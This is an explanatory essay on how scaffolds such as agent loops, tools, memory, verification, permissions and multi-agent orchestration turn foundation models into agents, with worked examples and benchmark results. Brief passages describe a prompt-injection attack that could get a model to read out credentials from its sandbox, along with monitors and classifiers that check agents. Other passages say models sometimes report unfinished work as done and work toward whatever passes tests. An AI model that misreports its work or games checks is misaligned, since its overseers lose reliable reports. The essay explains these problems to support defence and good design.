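# Scaffolding around AI models, and where human judgement sits in agentic systems

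## What is scaffolding, and what does a model lack without it?

Scaffolding is the software around an AI model that turns it into an agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps. The model itself is a foundation model, a large neural network that has learned from broad data, takes in text, images or other input, and outputs mostly text. ChatGPT in 2022 was little more than such a model behind a chat window. Newer products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code put the same kind of model inside a scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness". This program calls the model repeatedly, runs commands, stores notes and checks results. Coding agents are the most developed kind of agent, and most of the evidence about scaffolds comes from them.

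### What a bare model does

A language model completes text. Given "the cat sat on the", an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, it will almost certainly continue with "mat". Software converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns those back into text. A chat works the same way, except that the input is formatted as a conversation, which the model continues with the assistant's next reply.

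In a single call, a model can draw only on its weights, which are the numbers that training has set, and its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The output has to fit into that window along with the input (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

A model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it keeps the transcript and resends all of it with every new message. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Using the Messages API*, shows that a developer can even write some of the assistant's earlier replies by hand. The model will continue from them because it has no record of its own to compare them with. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores a conversation between requests, but it keeps the text on the company's servers rather than in the model,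 and only for a short time.

A bare model can only produce output. It can draft an email but not send it, and it can describe a change to a file but not make it. It has no access to today's prices or a company's database unless someone puts the information into the context window. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) add that models state invented facts, react strongly to the wording of a prompt, and have limited ability to verify the outcome of a long task. These weaknesses vary in degree between models, whereas the lack of memory and the inability to act follow from what a model call is and apply to every model.

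### Tool calls and the agent loop

A model can get outside information and take actions through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model outputs and the scaffold carries out. In Willison's example, the question is about the weather in San Francisco. The instructions at the top of the prompt describe a function that looks up the weather and give the format for requesting it. The model outputs the function's name and the city. The scaffold detects the request, runs the function, adds the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the text and calls the model again, which can now answer from that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives a description of each tool and the results, but not the code that produces them. A coding agent's most powerful tool is usually the command line, because it can be used for almost anything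 a programmer does on a computer.

Put the tool call inside a loop and the result is an agent. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, settles on a definition in a few words: agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In simplified code, the loop looks like this:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's request]

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    append reply to history
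    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)
        append result to history
```

The neural network runs in one line, `model(history)`. Everything else is ordinary software, and Willison reckons a simple version takes only a few dozen lines, though a good one takes much more work. The loop normally ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. It can also end because the output has reached its length limit or the model has refused the request. Builders commonly cap the number of rounds as well, a practice Willison quotes from Anthropic's advice.

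Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the scaffold has to send the whole history each time. If every round adds about *k* tokens, then *n* rounds send roughly *kn*²/2 tokens, so a run twice as long sends about four times as much text. Providers reduce the computation by reusing earlier work for the unchanged part of the prompt, but the history still has to fit in the context window, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction.

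Memory is information that the scaffold keeps outside the model, in files or databases, and brings back into the context window when the task needs it. A common form is a text file of project rules that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. Orchestration means deciding which model call or agent does what, in what order, and how the results fit together. The loop above involves hardly any orchestration, since one model works step by step with a single history. Other systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which an agent plans a search and starts others to carry it out in parallel.

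Guo and colleagues define an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness, which they divide into six parts.

| Part of the scaffold | What it does | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns what happens outside into input for the model | Terminal output, screenshots, lists of changed lines |
| Context manager | Selects what enters the context window, and in what form | Instructions, retrieved files, summaries |
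| Control loop | Moves the work from step to step | Retries, handovers, stopping rules |
| Action interface | Turns the model's output into operations | Commands, file edits, web requests |
| State and artifact store | Keeps what must outlast a single call | Plans, logs, saved versions |
| Verification and governance | Checks, limits and repairs the work | Tests, permission rules, undoing changes |

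The last row includes verifiers, the engineers' term for anything that judges a result, whether a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person.

The boundary of a scaffold is partly a matter of convention. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, counts all code, configuration and execution logic other than the model. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), counts the instructions and tools but treats the interfaces through which people use Codex as separate. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) offers a more practical division between the inner harness that a company builds into the coding agent it sells and the outer harness that customers add, with rules for their project and checks that suit their code. Two teams using the same agent may therefore have rather different scaffolds.

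### The same bug, with and without a scaffold

Suppose a shop's monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month, and a developer wants to fix it.

With a bare model, the developer finds the function that selects the orders, pastes it into a chat window and describes the fault. The function treats "31 March" as the first moment of that day, so it leaves out nearly everything customers buy on the 31st. The model proposes a version that includes the whole day. The developer copies the new code into the project and runs the tests, and a second report now fails. Whoever wrote that report had noticed the fault years ago and worked around it by requesting one extra day, which now brings in orders from April. The model could not have taken this into account, because the second report was not in its context window. The developer then copies the error message and the other file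 into the chat and asks again.

With an agent, the developer types the request once. The model's first output is a tool call to search the project for the report, and the scaffold runs the search and appends the results to the history. Further calls open the function, write a test with an order on 31 March, and run it. The test fails, which confirms the fault. The next call edits the function, and another runs all the tests. The scaffold adds the failure in the second report to the history like any other result, and the following calls open that file, remove the workaround and rerun the tests, which now pass. The model then writes a short message describing the change, and the loop ends because the message contains no tool call.

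The neural network may be identical in both cases, but in the first the developer fetched the files, ran the code and carried the results back by hand. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026), an experienced programmer, describes the frustration of copying code and command output to and from a chat window. On an existing codebase, he found this slower than doing the work himself.

Some scaffolds run the loop for many more steps. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that an agent at OpenAI can, from a single prompt, reproduce a bug, record a video of the failure, write the fix, test it in the running application, record a second video, respond to reviewers and merge the change into the product. He cautions that this depends heavily on the tools and structure his team built around that one project, and that others should not expect it without a similar investment.

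### From ReAct to "harness engineering"

The loop goes back to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Researchers already had models write out intermediate reasoning before an answer, known as chain of thought, and other projects had models choose actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. The researchers showed Google's PaLM model three to six worked examples, without further training, and let it alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. A thought changed nothing outside the model but stayed in the context for later steps. ReAct beat chain of thought at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) and fell slightly behind on questions that combine several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts or reasoning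 accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same step.

According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. It chained together outputs of GPT-4 to pursue whatever goal a user typed in, but the models of the time were not reliable enough for this. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, calculates that at 95% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time if no error can be repaired (0.95 to the power of 20). For the next year and a half, the leading products, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, left the person in charge and had the model suggest code. The coding agent Devin, an early attempt to return control to the model, completed only about 15% of the tasks in one outside test. In February 2025 Anthropic released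 Claude Code, which runs in a terminal, reads and writes files, executes commands, and uses permission rules instead of requiring approval for every change. By that September, Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, was calling it and OpenAI's Codex CLI a "genuine step change" because they could run the code they wrote and correct the errors. McAteer thinks Claude Code succeeded because models had by then become dependable enough for autonomy. Goedecke, an engineer who had tried to build a coding agent on GPT-3 before tool calls existed, also credits much of the improvement to better models, but sees a great deal of progress in the scaffolds too.

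This kind of work got its name later still. On 5 February 2026 Hashimoto wrote that he had taken to calling it "harness engineering", by which he meant that whenever an agent makes a mistake, the engineer changes its instructions or tools to prevent it from happening again. Six days later Lopopolo's post used the phrase in its title and described a product of about a million lines of code, none of it written by people. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, noticed that the post used the word "harness" only once in the body, and wondered whether OpenAI had borrowed it from Hashimoto as an afterthought. Osmani credits another engineer, Viv Trivedy, with coining the term. By June, Guo and colleagues were treating harness engineering as a phase in the history of the field, after prompt engineering and the design of workflows and context, and before the training of models specifically for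 work as agents. It is disputed whether such training will eventually make scaffolds unnecessary.

### Five places for human judgement

Human judgement, in this setting, means a decision that a person makes and that no explicit rule settles, about aims, quality, exceptions or acceptable risk. Lopopolo's engineers wrote no code, but they still set priorities, turned users' complaints into criteria for success and validated the outcomes. Böckeler adds a point about responsibility: human developers know that "our name is on the commit", and a coding agent has no such social accountability. In an agentic system a person's judgement can enter at five places:

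1. Choosing the goal: someone decides what the agent should achieve and what would count as success.
2. Designing the scaffold: someone decides which tools, information, checks and permissions the agent gets.
3. Approving actions: someone allows or refuses a particular step, such as deleting data or publishing code, before the agent takes it.
4. Checking results: someone judges whether the finished work is correct and good enough to use.
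5. Answering for outcomes: some person or organisation bears the responsibility when the work causes harm or fails.

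## How do tools, memory and orchestration work?

A scaffold has layers for acting, reading, remembering, checking and restricting, and a single repair job can show all of them. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice when the network is slow, and a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the cause. The shop's software has three million lines, which is about 30 million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. The Context (2026) reports a context window of a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so the code is about thirty times too large to fit. The token counts in this example are rough assumptions, meant only to show proportions.

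### A few general tools or many special ones

The model needs a way to reach the code. A builder could write a special tool for each job, such as finding a function, listing the tests or reading a log. But the builder would have to foresee every job, and each tool needs a description, which normally takes up space in the context window even when the task doesn't require the tool. The alternative is to give the model a text editor and a command line, which wasn't designed for agents but which models already know how to use. The model can then write its own searches and scripts. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only these two tools to reach 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, which was the best score at the time, in late 2024.

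It also lets the model control how much of a result enters the context window. The shop's payment log for one bad day might have 300,000 lines, far too many to read. The model can write a short script that groups the charges by order number and prints only the orders with two charges for the same amount. The 41 lines it prints use about 2,000 tokens. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%.

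General tools cause trouble when a command prints too much. One run of the shop's tests could add 100,000 tokens of progress messages to the history, and the scaffold would resend them with every later call. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler*, a summary of a project in which many agents wrote a compiler, recommends tests that print a few lines with the word ERROR and a reason, and save the details to a file. The scaffold also receives every command as a string of text, so a harmless search has the same form as a deletion. Builders therefore add special tools for some actions, such as a file-editing tool that can refuse to overwrite a file that has changed since the model last read it.

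### What happens when the context window fills

The agent starts with about 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, project rules and the developer's request. It searches for the code that creates a charge and opens only the matching files, a method engineers call retrieval on demand. Instructions can also be stored in files. With what Anthropic calls skills, the context window holds a short description of each set of instructions, and the model opens the full text, such as a guide to testing payments, when a task requires it. Retrieval fails when the model searches for the wrong thing. If the shop's programmers named the function "capture", a search for "charge" will miss it.

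If an average round of the loop adds 4,000 tokens, the window fills like this:

| Stage of the repair | Rounds | Tokens added | Tokens in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions, request | – | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Searching the code and the logs | 60 | 240,000 | 260,000 |
| Reproducing the double charge in a test | 45 | 180,000 | 440,000 |
| Writing a first fix, which fails an older test | 90 | 360,000 | 800,000 |
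| Compaction | – | −750,000 | 50,000 |
| Writing a second fix and running all tests | 50 | 200,000 | 250,000 |

At 800,000 tokens, the scaffold asks the model for a summary of the work so far, while the window still has room for the summary and the next reply. It then continues with the original 20,000 tokens, the 10,000-token summary and the last few rounds, which take up another 20,000.

Cost is another reason to keep the history short. By the time of the compaction, 195 calls have sent about 80 million tokens in total, since each call repeats everything before it. At $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they cost about $640. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text stored from an earlier call, which would reduce the bill to roughly $70. The discount applies only to the start of the prompt, up to the first change.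 A scaffold therefore puts the stable instructions and tool descriptions first and avoids adding or removing tools mid-session.

Compaction can lose important information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. In the shop, the summary might record that the first fix failed but not why, and the agent could then spend another 90 rounds on a variant of the same fix. Much depends on the model that writes the summary. On BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Anthropic attributes the gains to better choices about what to keep, but newer models are also better at searching in general, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

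Scaffolds can also use less drastic methods, like removing only old tool results (such as the contents of files that turned out to be irrelevant) or keeping the complete history outside the context window. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, the scaffold writes every event to a permanent log, and the agent can later fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular command.

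A more drastic option is a context reset, in which the scaffold clears the history and starts a fresh agent with only a written handover and the files on disk. Anthropic added resets because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window. Opus 4.5 no longer did this. A fresh agent starts without the clutter of a long session, but it will repeat any work that the handover leaves out.

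### Memory in files

Notes on disk survive both compaction and resets. Before its window fills, the agent in the shop might write this file:

```
double-charge.md
- 41 double charges on 3 May, all after a timeout in the payment client.
- Tried: refuse a second charge of the same amount within a minute.
  Fails test_two_gift_cards. Customers do buy the same thing twice.
- Next: check how the payment client numbers its retries.
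```

After the compaction, the model rereads the file and does not repeat the failed fix. This requires only a folder and tools for reading and writing files. On BrowseComp-Plus, a related search benchmark, adding such a folder raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2%.

The quality of an agent's notes matters more than their number. Anthropic compared two models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. The older one, Sonnet 3.5, had got no further than the second town. It had written 31 files, including two almost identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had won three of the game's badges. It had ten files organised into folders and a list of lessons from its own failures. One note described a wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along its whole length. Such a note saves time if it is correct, but a mistaken one would keep the agent from trying the wall again. Notes about software also go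 out of date when other people change the code.

### Verification loops

A model can report that a task is finished when it is not, so the scaffold runs checks and adds the results to the history. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* separates checks run by ordinary software, such as tests and style checkers, from judgements by another model. Ordinary checks are fast and cheap enough to run on every change, and a team can write error messages that include repair instructions for the agent. An AI reviewer costs more and its verdict can vary between runs, but it can detect, for instance, that two differently written functions do the same job.

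The agent's first fix in the shop refused any second charge of the same amount within a minute. The agent wrote a test for this fix, and it passed. But when the full test suite ran, it failed an older test in which a customer buys two identical gift cards. The repeat charges were actually caused by the payment client, which sent the charge again under a new number after a timeout, so the payment company could not recognise it as a repeat. The second fix creates one number per charge and reuses it for every retry.

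If nobody had written the gift-card test years earlier, the wrong fix would have passed every check. Böckeler finds that neither software checks nor AI reviewers reliably catch a misdiagnosed fault, a misunderstood instruction or an unnecessary feature. She also thinks many teams trust agent-written tests too much. These tests tend to repeat the agent's misunderstanding, as the first one in the shop did. In the compiler project, the agents worked towards whatever passed the tests, so the verifier had to be nearly perfect.

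### Permissions and sandboxes

An agent with access to a command line can delete data, publish secrets or spend money. Permission rules determine which actions the scaffold carries out at once, which it refuses and which need a person's approval. A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a virtual machine, that limits the damage a command can do. In the shop, the agent may read the code, edit its own copy and run tests without approval. Its sandbox has no connection to the payment company or the live database. Refunding the 41 customers needs approval because the shop cannot easily reverse a refund.

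Anthropic also suggests using reversibility to decide which actions need a dedicated tool. If the model runs a script called fix.py, the command does not show what the script will do. A refund tool, by contrast, has separate fields for the order and the amount, so the scaffold can check the amount against a limit, show the request to a person and log it. Alternatively, a second model can check whether each command is safe.

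A sandbox protects only what is outside it. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, the model's code ran in the same container as the access credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in a file or web page (prompt injection) only had to get the model to read out its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials to a store outside the sandbox, and a separate program now adds them to outgoing requests. Anthropic also separated the loop from the sandbox, so a container crash no longer destroys the session. The loop handles the crash like any other failed tool call, and the model can request a new container.

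### Workflows, subagents and parallel attempts

A single agent can use all of this, but the builder still has to decide whether the program or the model chooses the next step. In a fixed workflow, the program chooses. For every fault report, it might retrieve five files, ask the model for a fix, run the tests, allow one retry and send the result to a developer. The cost is predictable and failures are easy to trace. But this workflow would not have fixed the double charge, because the first diagnosis was wrong and the retry would have started from the same five files. An agent could have gone back to the logs, though nobody could have predicted the cost. Guo and colleagues describe the shift from workflows to agents as one from preparing the right input to reacting to results. Builders can also combine the two by fixing the main stages and letting an agent choose the steps within each.

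A lead agent can divide a task among subagents, each with its own context window. In the shop, three subagents could examine the logs, the payment code and the mobile app at the same time. If each reads 200,000 tokens and returns a 2,000-token report, the lead's history grows by 6,000 tokens instead of 600,000, but the lead never learns about anything the reports leave out. Claude Code has offered such teams since February 2026 (*Claude Code Swarms* (2026)). The measured gain can be small. Letting Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best runs with one agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and result, but do much worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

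In parallel attempts with selection, several agents try the whole task separately and a verifier picks one result. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five of them produce at least one correct fix 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The system's actual success rate is probably lower, because the verifier may not pick the correct fix and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

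Agents can also work in parallel and talk to each other. For the *Patterns and problems* study, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, they found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while separate agents found 21 using about 6.5 million. These totals overstate the team's advantage, because about half of its finds lay outside the folders that the separate agents had been told to search. Within the same folders, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They had only 12 finds in common, so developers concerned about security would have reason to use both.

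### When several agents help and when they hurt

The most systematic comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
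- A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns the work and checks the results.
- A decentralised team has no lead, and its members debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead and also lets members talk to each other.

Prompts, tools and the total computing budget stayed the same, so a team of agents had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, and the results differed greatly between tasks. The last column gives the change relative to the single agent's score.

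| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

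The average over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but this figure obscures important differences between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One reads the news, another reads the company's official filings, a third looks at operations, and the lead combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. In a centralised team, only the third agent did anything necessary. The first was assigned to the recipe, which took one instant lookup, and the second to the inventory, which every agent could already see.

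Coordination took up much of the shared budget. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for independent agents (58% more), 26.1 for decentralised teams (263% more), 27.7 for centralised teams (285% more) and 44.3 for hybrid teams (515% more). Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These error figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

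The researchers derived a rule of thumb from these results that adding agents tends to make things worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule held in 94% of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the two coding benchmarks. The broader finding that teams help less where one agent already does well also held up best under stricter statistical tests. The full statistical model was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting how well any of them would do. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, against 20% for guessing, but explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

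The 45% rule may not apply to every agent of late 2026, for several reasons. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A trial used 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average, little more than one round in the shop, and no team had more than nine members. Each score on the coding benchmarks is based on 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The independent teams also had no verifier to pick the best answer, so their poor results are weak evidence about parallel attempts with selection. Most importantly, the study fixed the budget, so it tested whether dividing the same amount of work among more agents is worthwhile. People often use teams for a different purpose, to spend more and finish sooner.

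Other work on the narrower question points the same way. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also compares systems with equal token budgets, and finds what its title states. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of different sizes build applications. Token use per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. Firms can also see the cost of coordination in their accounts. At one small software company, 57% of a week's spending on Claude went on turns that began with a message from another agent, and about 20% on turns started by a person (SoluTerminal, 2026, *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*).

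Coordination gets harder when the agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups that shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities improved the results for the shared budget. Preventing agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with the food order.

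### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest well-documented team project so far is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The run took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and produced 13 million lines. The ability to formalise a proof of this size was new, but the mathematics was already known. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result (The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

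In early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic reports that the effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me (DAPLab, 2026) arranges a project as a network of statements, each linked to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Any agent can split a statement into parts, and any other can look up which parts are ready for work. The platform keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof, so an agent can use a result before anyone has proved it, and many agents can work without editing the same text.

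In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it. According to the paper's day-by-day account, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma on the last day because it had argued a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had spent time on a proof. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but agents could still have wasted time looking for one.

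Dividing the work had drawbacks. Prove2Me checked each proof only against the statements it relied on, so the team had to recompile all 29,511 theorems outside the platform before it could call the whole proof sound. The agents also duplicated a lot of work. In an assessment about two weeks later, Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and that more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. The proof is correct, but mathematicians would find it hard to read or reuse.

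Peng, who alone directed the run, occasionally gave high-level instructions, such as to push for one of the major theorems "to be done soon". Anthropic states that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. This claim covers only the run itself. Peng had already chosen the problem and helped to design the platform, and the agents had failed without that platform.

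In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a repeat with 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher steering the agents. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database and submitted their proofs to a common repository. The run took 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens and a seventh as many lines as the original. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, two billion cost about $80,000, excluding input.

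Hardware was part of the problem in coordinating this many agents. When they all shared one machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the team had to stop or restart more than half of its runs of that size. In the final design, each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

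The repeat shows that general tools and a shared database can replace a specialised platform once the main steps of the proof are known. It is not evidence that a thousand agents are more efficient than dozens, because the model was newer and the agents received 59 intermediate milestones, the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the August run. The task also suited a team unusually well, since it splits into thousands of separate statements and Lean can check each proof with certainty. The scaffold sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each urging it to keep going.

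## What can a scaffolded model do that the same model cannot do alone?

Length is one of four limits on a model that works alone, meaning in one call and without tools. The August version of the Fermat proof was 13 million lines long, which is more than a context window of a million tokens can hold, so no single call could have produced it, however good the model.

| Limit | Why a single call runs into it | What a scaffold adds |
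|---|---|---|
| Computation | The network has a fixed number of layers, so each token gets a fixed number of consecutive steps | More calls, and a program that combines their results |
| Working memory | Input, reasoning and answer share one context window, and accuracy often drops before it is full | Files, variables and fresh contexts for parts of the task |
| Facts and actions | The weights stay as training left them, and the output is only text | Tools that look things up, run code and change things |
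| Accumulating errors | A mistake stays in the text that all later steps build on | Checks, retries and ways to undo a step |

A model without a scaffold can still write a chain of thought. Each token requires another pass through the network, so the model gets more computation by reasoning at length.

### How errors add up over many steps

In McAteer's calculation, a 20-step task with a 95% chance of success per step and no repairs had a 36% chance of success. If a verifier checks every step and the scaffold retries once when the verifier reports an error, the chance of getting a step right becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)·*c*·*p*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is the share of errors the verifier catches. With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, that is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988 per step, which gives the whole task a 0.988²⁰, or about 79%, chance of success.

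| Check after each step | Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half the runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| Catches 80% of errors, one retry | 98.8% | 79% | 30% | 58 steps |
| Catches every error, one retry | 99.75% | 95% | 78% | 277 steps |

The last column gives the length as ln(0.5)/ln(*q*), rounded up, where *q* is the success rate per step. The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Small gains in *q* greatly increase the length when *q* is already high. Raising *q* from 99% to 99.9% extends the length from 69 steps to 693.

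These figures assume that errors are independent, that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, that one uncaught error ruins the run, and that the verifier never rejects correct work. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, the 79% drops to 71%. If instead a retry works only half the time, because the model repeats its mistake, the 79% drops to 54%. The agent that misdiagnosed the double charge in the online shop could easily have repeated its mistake on a retry.

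Errors are not always independent, as Sinha and colleagues found with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed words with a number for each. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without a chain of thought, the open model Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the totals in the history with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of errors makes another error likely.

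Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. A scaffold can help models that don't reason first by removing failed attempts from their history.

Even an accurate model may lose its place in a task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models write down a counter and read it back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the history disrupted the count far more than the work on individual items. A scaffold can avoid this problem by keeping the count in an ordinary variable.

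### A search procedure around a simple model

Retries make a model more reliable at steps it can already do. A scaffold can also combine such steps into a computation that the model could not do in one pass. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for finding a path through a graph of points with one-way connections between them.

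Suppose a table lists 1,000 airports, with a 1 for every pair that has a direct flight and a 0 for every pair that does not. The question is whether a traveller can get from Accra to Lima with any number of changes. In the scaffold, the model only has to answer whether there is a direct flight from one given airport to another, which means looking up a single entry. A conventional program does the rest:

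```
visited  = {Accra}
frontier = {Accra}

while frontier is not empty:
    next = all airports b not in visited where
           model("direct flight from a to b?") = yes
           for some a in frontier
    visited  = visited + next
    frontier = next

answer = (Lima is in visited)
```

After three rounds, `visited` contains exactly the airports a traveller can reach with at most three flights. The program checks each pair at most once, so it makes at most a million calls (*N*² for *N* airports), and its lists use about three bits per airport.

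A model alone would have to answer from the whole table. Whether it can depends on how two classes of problems are related.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits made of gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and "are at least this many of the inputs on?". A longer input may require more gates, up to some fixed power of its length, but the number of layers stays the same. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have a fixed number of layers. Earlier research showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC⁰ circuits can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass.

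NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. To find a route to Lima, the machine guesses one flight after another and stores only the current airport and the number of flights so far. If a route exists, some series of guesses will find it. Path-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL, because very simple circuits can turn any problem in the class into a question about paths. If TC⁰ circuits could solve path-finding, they could therefore solve every problem in NL, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. If they are right, no model of fixed depth can find paths in graphs of every size.

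A chain of thought does not change this if it is short, meaning that its length grows only with the logarithm of the input size. The flight table has a million entries, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible chains of 20 tokens. A circuit with a separate part for each chain can check them all at once, using only two more layers.

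The theorem depends on the unproved conjecture that NL lies outside TC⁰, and widely believed conjectures have turned out to be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the difficulty of a standard logic problem, was disproved in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has since given up predicting what AI will prove next, as he writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). A proof of the conjecture may not be close. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about computing with polynomials. But Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and NL and TC⁰ are both traditional classes.

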